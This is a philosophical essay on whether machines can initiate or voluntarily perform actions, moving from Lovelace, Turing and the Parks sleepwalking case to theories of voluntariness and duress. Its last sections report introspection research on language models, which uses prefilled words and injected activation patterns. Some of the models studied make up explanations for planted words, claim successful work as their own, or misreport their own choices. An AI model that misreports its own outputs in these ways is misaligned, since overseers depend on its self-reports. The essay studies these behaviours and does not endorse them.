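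### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Doubts about whether a machine can start anything are older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, controlled by punched cards, that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it had no pretensions to originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

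In the copyright case, the D.C. Circuit judges quoted a similar opinion given in 1978 by a commission that Congress had set up. The commission compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it "an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. American patent officials still hold this view. According to Mondaq's *The Final Word?*, their November 2025 guidance treats artificial intelligence as a sophisticated tool, similar to a laboratory instrument.

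Alan Turing answered several readings of Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One reading is that a machine never does anything really new. Turing responded by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. Another reading is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing rejected this. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

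The point about surprise is true but doesn't show much about initiation. The weather surprises us too, and a friend whose every reaction I can predict still acts. Surprise depends on what the observer knows, but initiation is supposed to depend on the thing observed. Turing saw part of this problem. He expected a critic to credit his surprise to a creative mental act of his own rather than to the machine, and he answered that the same could be said of surprises from a man or a book.

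Turing's remarks on learning, later in the same paper, do more damage to Lovelace's claim. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so it would be odd to insist that the machine could do only what its teacher knew how to order. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes present-day machine learning similarly. Sales (2025) says such systems generate answers that "may not even be foreseen or controlled by their programmers", so that the machine seems to stand between any human agency and the result.

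In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play draughts better than he could. But in 1960 he denied that it had a will or originated anything, arguing that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, except when it malfunctions. He was right in the sense that the moves followed from a procedure he had written, but he could not have known how to order those moves, because he was the weaker player. Lovelace's remark conflates the idea that a machine only carries out its instructions, which was true of Samuel's program, with the idea that whoever gives the instructions knows what they will lead to, which was not.

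### Programs, genes and upbringing

A defender of Lovelace can drop the idea about knowledge and rely on where the instructions came from. A program's code, training and input determine what it does. People supplied the code and arranged the training, so whatever the program does began with those people.

This argument faces an obvious difficulty, because other people shape us too. Parents supply a child's genes, and parents and teachers arrange much of her education. When she signs a lease at forty, we don't conclude that her parents started that action. For the argument to work against machines alone, programming or training must differ from genes and upbringing in a way that affects whether something can start an action.

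One candidate is design, since engineers build a program for a purpose and parents do not design a child. A case from the philosopher Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) can be used to test whether this matters. A goddess called Diana creates a human embryo in a deterministic world. She chooses its exact makeup because she has worked out that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up, considers his options and does it. Mele asks whether Ernie acts freely and is responsible, and philosophers disagree. But it would be strange to say that Ernie did nothing, because he deliberated and acted just as he would have if the same embryo had formed by chance. So design, even with perfect foresight, does not by itself prevent something from being an agent, though it may still affect who deserves the blame.

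Another candidate is the degree of control. A remote-controlled toy car turns left because someone presses a button at that moment, and it is natural to say that the person began the turn. A chess program is different, because the programmer does not choose its moves and may lose to it. Engineers have even less control over a language model's answers. They run an automatic procedure that adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the output scores well on some measure, rather than writing rules for the answers. By this standard, training is closer to schooling than to steering, because the engineers choose the examples and the measure, as a school chooses its syllabus and exams, but do not choose the answer to a question that nobody has yet asked.

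People can reject their upbringing, as when a woman whose parents raised her to take over the family bakery decides to become a sailor. Many programs cannot revise their aims in this way. In most language models the numerical settings stay fixed during use, although a system with a memory can change what it does in response to earlier events. This difference is real but one of degree, and the woman's ability to question her parents' plans also had earlier causes. People who never question what they learned as children can still start a conversation or open a door.

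The defenders of agent causation will point instead to determinism. Engineers build digital computers so that the same program with the same data gives the same result. Even a language model's random draws usually come from a formula that produces the same draws whenever it starts from the same number. On Steward's view, such a program settles nothing, because everything was fixed once the data and the starting number were in place. Replacing the formula with a device that measures radioactive decay would leave the outcome open, but a radium atom inside the computer doesn't seem to settle anything more than one outside it does.

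Determinism may be a good reason to deny that present-day computers initiate anything, but it has nothing to do with their having been programmed. A computer that came together by accident in a scrapyard, with no programmer, would be just as deterministic. If human brains were deterministic too, then by the same reasoning we would not initiate anything either. The argument from programming therefore either fails or depends on the unproven claim that human brains are not deterministic.

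A follower of Aristotle could set a weaker requirement for initiation. A cat that leaps off a wall moves because of processes within it, while a cat that someone throws off the wall does not, so we could say that the leaping cat started its own movement whether or not determinism is true. But in this sense an alarm clock also starts its own ringing at seven, through processes within it, while its owner is asleep. If that is enough for initiation, the stronger form of the causal condition no longer excludes simple machines. We could exclude the clock by adding that the movement must serve some want of the thing's own, but then we would be relying on the rationality condition.

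Suppose that Thaler had left DABUS running overnight and found only the design for the container in the file the next morning. This would strengthen his claim that he was not the inventor, but it would not satisfy Chisholm, who could trace the design back through the program's workings to Thaler starting it the evening before. Suppose instead that DABUS had produced a thousand designs, nearly all of them useless, and Thaler had picked out the container. He would then have a much better claim to be the inventor, even though DABUS would have produced each design in the same way.

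## A sleepwalker who killed: agency as voluntary action

A movement can start inside a person without the person choosing to make it. Early in the morning of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, who were asleep. He killed his mother-in-law, Barbara Ann Woods, with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a nearby police station and told the officers, "I just killed someone with my bare hands". At his trial he said he had been sleepwalking.

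Parks could act voluntarily when he was awake, so he meets the voluntariness condition whatever happened that night. His case tests Mill's stronger claim that every action is voluntary. If Mill was right and Parks was telling the truth, then nobody did anything to Barbara Ann Woods, even though she died of stab wounds.

### The evidence and the acquittal

Chief Justice Lamer described the evidence in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992). Parks had lost money betting on horses, stolen about $30,000 from his employer, and lost his job when his boss found out. But he got on well with his wife's parents, who had supported him through this, and his mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant". They were expecting him for supper that day to talk over his problems.

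Five doctors testified for the defence. They had been sceptical at first, but all concluded that Parks had been sleepwalking. Several of his relatives also sleepwalked. The doctors told the jury that he could not have intended what he did, understood it or stopped himself. Frank Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, explained that in deep sleep the cortex, the part of the brain that controls thinking and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma". Older structures, which evolved in lower animals for moving and responding to stimuli, keep working. The prosecution had its own experts in the courtroom but chose not to call them.

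The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. The prosecution appealed, arguing that he should have been found not guilty by reason of insanity, a verdict that could have led to his detention. It lost in the Ontario Court of Appeal and in the Supreme Court.

In the Supreme Court, Justice La Forest treated automatism, or unconscious behaviour, as part of the requirement that the accused acted voluntarily, although lawyers call it a defence. That requirement belongs to the *actus reus*, the outward part of a crime, as opposed to the guilty mind. Once the accused has produced some evidence of automatism, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he acted voluntarily. If it fails, the accused goes free, unless his condition came from what the law calls a disease of the mind.

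Whether sleepwalking is such a disease depends partly on public safety. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal upheld an insanity verdict on Burgess, who had hit a sleeping friend with a video recorder. A doctor had testified that Burgess's sleepwalking was pathological and could recur, whereas in Parks's case a sleep specialist called the risk of another attack "infinitesimal". In *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism*, the legal scholars Grant and Spitz complained that the judges in *Parks* did not make the line between the two kinds of automatism clear enough. But that line has little to do with agency, because a judge who puts a sleepwalker on either side of it has already accepted that he did not act voluntarily. The philosophical question is what the sleepwalker lacked that voluntary action requires.

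### Aristotle on force and ignorance

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an action voluntary if its origin is in the person who does it and that person knows the particular circumstances. The first requirement fails when the wind or captors carry someone off. The second fails when a man spears his own son, mistaking him for an enemy.

Nobody carried Parks to the house, and his own muscles moved the knife, so the origin of the act seems to have been in him. If so, he lacked the knowledge that voluntary action requires. Aristotle adds that something done through ignorance is fully involuntary only if the person is sorry afterwards, and Parks was plainly horrified.

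This gives the right verdict, but for a reason that seems too weak. The man with the spear knows he is throwing it at somebody and means to hit him, whereas Parks, if the doctors were right, did not know he was doing anything at all. Aristotle could answer that the first requirement fails too, because he says that when the origin of a movement is in a person, it is up to him whether to make it. If Parks could not have stopped himself, it wasn't up to him. But then "origin" means more than a cause inside the body, and we need to know what makes a movement up to someone.

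Voluntary action cannot require deliberation. Aristotle says that children and other animals act voluntarily but do not choose, since he reserves "choice" for decisions that come from deliberating. A dog that steals a sausage from a plate knows enough about the plate and the sausage to do so voluntarily. This makes the sleepwalker harder to classify. Parks drove 23 kilometres, so something in him must have registered the bends in the road. If that sort of perception counts as knowledge in a dog, perhaps it should count in Parks too, and then his driving was voluntary in the way an animal's movements are, even if his killing of his mother-in-law was not. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to say that information about the road guided Parks's hands although Parks himself did not have it.

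### Volitions and Ryle's regress

Mill and the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought the difference lay in what causes the movement. Austin, whom Hyman quotes, wrote that "a movement which follows a volition, is an act". A sleepwalker's arm and a waking attacker's arm might move in the same way, but only the attacker's movement would follow an act of will. The theory seems to fit the medical evidence, since the jury heard that investigators had found no volition in sleepwalking. But the witness explained volition as deciding to do one thing rather than another, and we often move without deciding in that sense, as when we scratch an itch.

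The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the theory in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He pointed out that nobody reports having performed five quick and easy volitions and two slow and difficult ones before lunch, but his main argument was a dilemma.

1. According to the theory, what makes a movement voluntary is that a volition causes it.
2. The volition is either voluntary or not.
3. If it is voluntary, an earlier volition must have caused it, and a still earlier one must have caused that, without end.
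4. If it is not voluntary, it cannot make the movement voluntary. It would be absurd, Ryle thought, to say that I pulled the trigger voluntarily if my volition to pull it was not voluntary.

Defenders of volitions usually reject the third step. The theory is about what makes *movements* voluntary, and a volition is not a movement. Similarly, an official's stamp can make a document valid without being stamped itself. Hugh McCann argued in the 1970s that volitions are active by their own nature, and Carl Ginet later suggested that we can recognise them by a distinctive feeling of doing something.

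This stops the regress. But if a mental event can be active without a volition behind it, perhaps raising an arm can be too, and then volitions would have nothing to explain. The volitionist needs independent evidence for them. William James, in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890), discussed a patient who had lost all feeling in his limbs. If a doctor held a limb still while the patient, unable to see it, tried to move it, the patient believed that he had moved it. Something evidently took place in him when he tried. But this doesn't show that a separate act of will precedes every successful movement, because trying to raise an arm and raising it may be a single event when nothing gets in the way.

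### The voluntary act requirement

A requirement much like Austin's definition survives in criminal law. The American Law Institute published its Model Penal Code in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Under the Code, a person is guilty of an offence only if his liability rests on conduct that includes a voluntary act, or a failure to do something he was physically able to do. The drafters did not say what a voluntary act is. They listed what is not one:

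- a reflex or convulsion;
- a movement during unconsciousness or sleep;
- conduct under hypnosis;
- any other movement that does not come from the person's effort or determination, whether conscious or habitual.

The reference to habit prevents the last item from excusing a driver who changes gear without thinking about it.

Conduct only has to *include* a voluntary act, so a person can be guilty of harm he did while unconscious. In 1956 New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of Emil Decina, a driver whose car had killed four children while he was having an epileptic seizure. He had chosen to drive, knowing that he was prone to seizures. If Parks had known that he became violent in his sleep and had still gone to bed with his car keys beside him, a prosecutor could have made a similar argument.

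The Code also defines an "act" as a bodily movement "whether voluntary or involuntary", a definition that philosophers tend to overlook. Under the Code, a sleepwalker who stabs someone performs an act, although the state may not punish him for it, while on Austin's definition he performs none. Both definitions lead to an acquittal, so when courts acquit sleepwalkers, that is not evidence that sleepwalkers perform no act.

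### Treading on an ant and being carried to bed

Hyman thinks that Mill and Austin confused the distinction between active and passive with that between voluntary and not voluntary. On his account, only ignorance and compulsion stop an act from being voluntary, so a voluntary act doesn't need a special mental event before it. He also denies that being voluntary is what makes something an action.

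Hyman gives the example of a man who unknowingly treads on an ant. Austin could reply that the man's act was his step, which was voluntary, and that the ant's death was only a consequence. Davidson would say that the step and the killing are one action, and his followers could add that it is voluntary under the first description but not the second. Hyman rejects this way of counting actions. Even if he is right, the example only shows that we can do one thing non-voluntarily by doing another voluntarily. To refute Mill, he needs an action that involves nothing voluntary, such as pulling up a blanket while asleep.

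He has a good explanation of why the confusion lasted so long. Philosophers concentrated on bodily movements, such as raising an arm, and people are usually aware of what their limbs are doing. If the standard example had been killing ants, which people often do without noticing, nobody would have thought that all action is voluntary.

A person can also be passive voluntarily. A child may choose to let her father carry her to bed. She is passive, since he does the carrying, but he carries her with her agreement. Exile and poverty can be voluntary as well. Hyman points out that we rely on this idea whenever we ask whether someone consented, for instance in the law of rape, where the question is whether a person underwent something voluntarily. Aristotle also says, in Book V of the *Ethics*, that a person can be harmed voluntarily.

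Volitions do not help explain these cases. Suppose one man lets himself fall asleep, knowing he could stay awake, while another struggles to stay awake and fails. Both fall asleep because they are tired, but only the first does so voluntarily. Being picked up by her father is voluntary on the child's part if she is content for him to do it and knows she can say no. She need not have done anything beforehand, so a volitionist cannot always point to an earlier act of will, such as a patient's when signing a consent form before an operation.

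Sometimes an act seems voluntary even though the person had no power to refuse. In Locke's example, people carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and lock the door. The man wakes up and is glad to stay. Locke says that he stays voluntarily, although he could not leave. Hyman's definition can explain this, because compulsion makes an act non-voluntary only if it is the reason the person does it, and the lock is not the reason the man stays.

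### Two witnesses who lied

In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), the English Court of Appeal quashed the perjury convictions of two young women who had witnessed a wounding but lied in court by failing to identify the man on trial. One of a group of men had warned Hudson that they would cut her up if she told the truth, and he was sitting in the public gallery when she gave evidence. Lord Widgery, whom Patterson quotes in Jotwell, reasoned that threats of death or serious injury can overbear a person's will, so that the offence is "no longer the voluntary act of the accused".

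The two women lied intentionally to protect themselves, whereas Parks intended nothing. *Intentional Is Not Voluntary* (Carbonell Palasí, 2022) distinguishes three uses of "voluntary", which helps explain how the word can cover such different cases. It can mean that we are able to control what we are doing, that we do it without reluctance, or that nobody has coerced or manipulated us into it. Parks had lost control, while Hudson and Taylor controlled what they said but had been coerced. Lord Widgery's image of an overborne will makes their situation sound more like Parks's than it was.

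Some judges and many scholars have therefore concluded that a threat influences a choice without making the act any less voluntary. Hudson, for example, could have told the truth and risked an attack. In a 1975 case about a man whom the IRA had forced to drive its gunmen, Lord Simon said that duress deflects the will without destroying it. Aristotle mostly agrees. He says that a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm does something "mixed" but nearer to the voluntary, because the captain chooses it at the time, even though nobody would choose it for its own sake.

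Hyman worries that this view could leave the law with no justification for accepting duress as a defence, but another justification is possible. The Model Penal Code treats duress separately from the voluntary act requirement, and allows the defence if a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted the threat. We can then say that Hudson lied voluntarily and still excuse her, because it would be unfair to punish her for giving way when most decent people would have done the same.

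Hyman accepts that Hudson could have resisted, but denies that she therefore lied voluntarily. When people say "I had no choice", they rarely mean that nothing else was possible. In his view, whether they really had a choice depends on how serious the threat was and on the value of what they gave up by yielding. Whether they acted voluntarily may also depend on what they believed their options were. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does not do so voluntarily, but someone who betrays a friend to avoid a torn coat does. In *Rethinking Duress* (2016), Patterson accepts that duress makes an act non-voluntary but thinks there may be cases, especially of economic pressure, where the law should still refuse the defence.

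Hyman's view fits the way we talk about threats better than Lord Widgery's does, but it makes voluntariness depend on facts outside the person. Suppose two witnesses receive the same threat, think it over in the same way, and lie. One lie leads to a small fine for a stranger, and the other to life in prison for another. The witnesses gave up things of very different value by yielding, so Hyman may have to say that only the second lied voluntarily. That could be right if we are deciding whom to blame, but it would be very odd to say that the second witness was more of an agent, or that only she did something.

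Carbonell Palasí argues that deception, like a threat, can make an action not voluntary. He thinks that if someone lies to Elizabeth to make her give money to a charity, she may give it intentionally but not voluntarily. Giving the money is still something she does, however.

The table shows how the three accounts classify these cases.

| Is it voluntary? | Aristotle | Volition theory | Hyman |
|---|---|---|---|
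| Parks's attack | No, he did not know what he was doing | No, there was no volition | No, he acted from ignorance |
| Killing an unseen ant | No | The step is, and the death is its effect | No |
| A child agreeing to let her father carry her | Probably | No, unless an earlier volition counts | Yes |
| Lying under a grave threat | More yes than no | Yes | No |

### Did Parks kill her?

Parks was still an agent while he slept, just as he was still able to speak English. None of the judges thought he was to blame. It is less clear whether the attack was something he did, and the judges' words support both answers. La Forest treated voluntariness as belonging to the outward part of the crime, which suggests that part of the act itself was missing. But Lamer wrote that the sleepwalker had, "although innocently, committed an act of violence".

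If a convulsion had thrown Parks's arm against someone lying beside him, few people would say that he had hit her. The drive and the attack were different because they were organised. He had to find the house, and his movements had to fit the objects around him. Hyman counts a movement as a person's own if it results from the person's cognitive and motor systems working together, and by that standard Parks probably acted. Bianchi's test is whether the brain's executive system was coordinating the other systems. By that test, Parks probably did not act if the doctors were right about his cortex.

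Later research suggests that Ervin's account was too simple. In 2000 Claudio Bassetti and colleagues published a scan of a young man's brain during sleepwalking. Some regions were active, as in waking life, while large areas at the front and sides of the cortex stayed subdued. In a 2013 review, Antonio Zadra and colleagues reported that many adult sleepwalkers remember parts of what they did and can give a reason for it, such as escaping from danger. In 1950 an Australian jury acquitted a woman who had killed her daughter with an axe while dreaming that soldiers were attacking the girl. She apparently had an aim and a false belief, like Aristotle's man with the spear, but there was no evidence that Parks had either.

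The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested a way to tell such cases apart. We can ask people why they are doing something, and the question does not apply if they sincerely answer, "I wasn't aware that I was doing it". In *The Voluntary and the Involuntary*, Teichmann (2014) develops her idea, arguing that actual or possible reasons explain more about the voluntary than the ability to do otherwise does. The Australian woman could have answered that she was saving her daughter, whereas Parks could not have given any reason. On the evidence the jury heard, it is reasonable to say that the woman acted in a terrible delusion and that Parks did not act, at least in the sense in which adults normally do.

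That qualification leaves room for a simpler kind of action. According to Ervin, the brain structures still working in Parks are the ones lower animals use to get around and find food. If a lizard acts when it runs under a stone, it is hard to deny that Parks did something similar when similar structures carried him across town. One difference is that a lizard may have no higher system to bypass. The behaviour these structures produce is the lizard's own, whereas in Parks they were working without most of what normally makes his behaviour his.

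Imagine a creature that spends its whole life in the state Parks was in that night. It finds food and defends itself, but it never knows that it is doing so and can never stop itself. If this creature is an agent, the voluntariness condition is false. Hyman would call it an agent, as he does wasps. Defenders of the condition would say that it only looks like one. People disagree about this creature for the same reasons they disagree about Parks, so it is not a clear enough case to refute the condition.

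### What a thermostat lacks

Taken literally, Hyman's definition counts even a thermostat's switching as voluntary. This cannot be right, but the definition is surprisingly hard to repair.

Hyman's definition requires the absence of ignorance rather than knowledge, even though requiring knowledge would exclude the thermostat, which knows nothing. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his reason. Suppose a driver correctly believes he is going the wrong way down a one-way street, but does not *know* it because he was told by someone unreliable. He can hardly plead that he did not do it voluntarily. Lacking knowledge is therefore different from being ignorant, and the thermostat satisfies the definition because it lacks knowledge without being ignorant.

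A better repair is to limit the definition to things that are capable of choice. A stone is unmarried but is not a bachelor, because the word applies only to those who could marry. Hyman seems to have such a limit in mind, since he calls his definition rough and says that voluntariness is roughly about choice versus compulsion. But it is then hard to say what a capacity for choice involves. It can't require deliberation, because small children can agree to let someone carry them without deliberating. It must also involve more than being able to go either of two ways, because a thermostat can switch the heating on or off.

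Ignorance and threats, the two things that make an act non-voluntary, suggest a better answer. To act from ignorance, a being must be wrong about its situation and act on the mistake. To give in to a threat, it must have something to lose and compare giving in with resisting. A dog can do both. It may eat poisoned meat because it does not know about the poison, and it may stay off the sofa because it expects a scolding.

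A thermostat at best partly meets this standard for agency. If we hold a candle under one in a cold room, the heating stays off, and Dennett would let us say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is warm. But we can't threaten it. We can jam its switch, which is the kind of force in Aristotle's example of a man carried off by the wind, but we can jam a door in the same way, so being subject to such force doesn't make the thermostat an agent.

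Other machines can compare alternatives without having anything to lose. A chess program calculates which positions would follow from each of its possible moves, and it will give up a rook to save its queen, but losing the queen would not make the program worse off. Programs like this have been choosing since the 1950s if choosing only requires comparing alternatives, but not if a chooser must also have something to lose.

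## A language model asked whether it meant a word

Unlike a chess program, a language model will answer if we ask whether it meant to write a particular word. We use people's answers to such questions to separate voluntary acts from slips. A model's answer is harder to trust because the model learned to write from text in which people explain what they meant, so it could produce a convincing explanation even if it had never meant anything.

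In October 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Signs of introspection in large language models*, which describes experiments designed to get round this problem. The company's researcher Jack Lindsey altered the models' internal activity and looked at how their answers changed, rather than relying on the answers alone.

### The word "bread"

A language model generates each piece of text based on all the text before it. A user can therefore write part of the model's answer, called a prefill, and the model will normally continue as if it had written that part itself. Lindsey (2026) used prefills in a four-step experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

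1. He showed the model a sentence and asked it to say the word that came to mind.
2. He filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", that had nothing to do with the sentence.
3. He asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model usually replied that it was an accident.
4. He ran the same conversation again, but this time he added a pattern of activity for "bread" inside the model at the point where it was reading the sentence, before the word appeared. When he asked the same question, the model was more likely to reply that it had meant the word.

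To find the pattern, Lindsey used the fact that a model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. He recorded the activations just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for the same request about other words:

pattern for bread = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The remainder is roughly what is specific to bread. He could then add it to the model's activations at different strengths, at any point in a conversation.

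The text is identical in steps 3 and 4. If the model had worked out from the text alone what it would probably have said, it would have written both times that "bread" was an accident. The answer must therefore depend partly on the model's earlier internal activity.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used another model to judge the replies. He also ran controls, in case any disturbance would have had the same effect. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.1.

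| What Lindsey added | How often the model disowned the word |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Usually |
| The matching pattern, before the word | Clearly less often |
| The pattern for an unrelated word, before the word | More often than with the matching pattern |
| The matching pattern, only after the word | About as often as with nothing added |

The model might have disowned the word less often only because the added pattern had garbled the sentence, so Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly.

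He tested nine released Claude models. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of them, but many of the others showed it to some extent. Adding the pattern at a layer slightly past the network's halfway point worked best. Adding it about two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best in his other experiments, had no effect. He takes this as evidence that the models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves. These mechanisms are also unreliable. When he asked Opus 4.1 in another experiment whether it noticed an added "thought", it detected the thought and named it correctly in only about 20% of trials, even under the best conditions.

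### An intention or a likely word?

Lindsey describes the model as checking its earlier "intentions", but he also offers a more modest explanation, that it checks how likely the word was, given its earlier activity. Someone who smells toast when asked for the first word that comes to mind is likely to say "bread", but that doesn't mean they intended to say it. The added pattern may likewise have made the word more likely without creating an intention to say it. The gap between likelihood and intention is smaller in a model than in a person, because a model draws its next word from its own predictions, but a system can still predict that it might say something without having settled on saying it.

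*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a follow-up on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, gives better evidence that a model can settle on something in advance. The researchers gave the model open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. In fifty attempts at each request, the version trained as an assistant kept returning to a few topics, while the version without that training gave much more varied answers. The researchers then wrote the beginnings of some answers themselves, such as "Haggis is", and had the model report whether someone had done so.

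In five of the subject areas the model reliably detected the insertion, giving a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that the beginning was not its own. But when the researchers replaced its stored activity from "think of a food" with its activity from "describe haggis", the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had picked its own topic and the researchers swapped in the stored activity for a different one, it wrongly reported an insertion in all eight areas they tried.

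The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it began its report. So the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report, using a record from before the answer. People may do something similar. I may not consider whether I meant to leave a door open until someone asks, and then answer from memory. The swap result is the best evidence so far that a model's report can depend on what it was previously set to do. But Lindsey is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

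An independent group that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute found that models are much less dependable when the inserted text is more plausible (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). The group asked models about simple preferences, such as whether they preferred independent games or blockbusters, and inserted answers that favoured the option the model didn't prefer. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned only 9 to 35% of these answers, depending on where they were inserted, though it never disowned an answer it had written. Asking in a more revealing way raised the figure to 95% for one kind of insertion.

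Wang and colleagues also found that the models relied on clues unrelated to intention. Whether a model called a text foreign depended mainly on the text's style. On programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work.

Other researchers have repeated the test in which models look for an added "thought". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that open models can notice that something is unusual but often make up what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, co-written by Lindsey, found that the ability to notice came from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that models only imitate how people talk about their thoughts, because models learn most of that imitation in the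 initial training.

### People who defend choices they did not make

People also misreport their own choices. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to a summary in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

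Wu found the same thing when 50 people compared answers written by AI systems. After some of their choices, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

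The evidence does not show that models know their own minds better than people do. Lindsey's inserted words were random, and a random word is easier to spot than a similar face. Wu also ran a closer comparison, in which fifteen models chose between two answers and were then told that they had preferred the other one. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But the models could reread what they had written. When Wu had them give only a choice, without written reasons, four of them were fooled significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

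Choice blindness experiments change the outcome but not the person's memory, whereas Lindsey also changed the model's record of what came before. A closer human comparison is a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, which showed that people, too, can mistake an imposed act for their own if a relevant thought comes first. A participant and a secret accomplice moved a computer cursor together over pictures of small objects. The participant heard a word such as "swan" through headphones, and the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Participants were more likely to think they had intended the stop if they heard the word a few seconds beforehand than if they heard it half a minute before or just after.

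When Lindsey's models accepted the inserted word, they also made up explanations of why it had come to mind. We know these explanations were false because Lindsey had picked the word at random. In the "bread" example, the explanation was so strange that the model then withdrew it. The model's claim to have meant the word should therefore be assessed differently from its explanation. The claim depended on real earlier activity, although Lindsey had planted it, while the explanation was made up afterwards.

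The same kind of story appears when nobody has planted anything. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes tests in which models had to report a secret choice. The models recovered the choice perfectly when it was in the text they could read, but otherwise there was no particular choice to recover. Once random sampling had picked one and the researchers had added it to the text, the models' later preferences followed that pick about 99% of the time, and so did their explanations. The explanations gave reasons for the pick, but nothing in the test showed that those reasons had led to it.

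None of this shows whether a model acts voluntarily. The people in Johansson and Hall's experiment chose a face voluntarily, even if they later defended the wrong one, so someone can make a choice and still report it badly. A system can also report accurately on its output without having produced it voluntarily. A printer that compared each page with the file it received could report that a stray line was not in the file, but nobody would say that the printer had meant to print the other lines.

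### List's three conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List, a philosopher in Munich, proposes a way to decide, without asking a machine, whether it chooses. He counts something as having free will if and only if it meets three conditions.

- *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there is more than one thing it could do.
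- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but someone sleepwalking or acting from a compulsion does not. To find out whether a machine meets them, List asks whether we need to describe it as an agent with options to explain what it does. We explain why someone voted for a party by describing the parties she could have chosen and what she wanted from a government. A complete list of the events in her brain would not give us this explanation, even though her wants exist only because of such events. Similarly, he argues, a program made up of simple operations may still be correctly described in terms of goals.

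His third condition has two tests. Suppose I raise my arm to vote "yes" in a committee. My intention made the difference if I would not have raised my arm without it, and if I would still have raised it, with the same intention, in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of my brain is too specific to pass the first test, since I would still have raised my arm if a few of my neurons had been different.

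List's second condition seems to exclude ordinary computers, because a computer's exact state determines what it does next. List replies that the answer depends on the level at which we describe the machine. A description of its beliefs and goals leaves out most of the detail, so it fits many exact states. Those states may lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at that level.

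Steward, who thinks agents settle matters that were still open, could object that leaving details out of a description does not make the outcome open. If the exact state has already fixed the outcome, there is nothing left to settle, whether or not we mention that state. List would reply that agents are not found at the level of exact states, so possibilities at that level are the wrong ones to consider. This is a plausible account of what we mean when we tell a friend she could have ordered the soup, since we are not making a claim about her neurons. Those who think free will requires a physically open future will not accept this reply.

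List thinks we should say that a system chooses only if this explains it clearly better than we could otherwise, not whenever we can describe it that way. We can explain a thermostat just as well without saying that it believes or chooses anything, and List says the same of a simple chess computer. He treats a good explanation as evidence of agency and not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. His view therefore doesn't make free will a by-product of our ignorance that would vanish if we understood a system's mechanism well enough. Complexity isn't enough for agency either. The weather is very complicated, but attributing goals to a storm doesn't help a forecaster.

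List leaves open whether any current system passes. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist, argues that some do. His main real example, according to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, is Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play Minecraft. Such systems set themselves goals, break them into plans and revise the plans when they fail. His other example is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela thinks the only workable way to explain either is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will and does not claim that these systems are conscious. List broadly agrees but would drop the word "functional", which he thinks makes the freedom sound second-rate.

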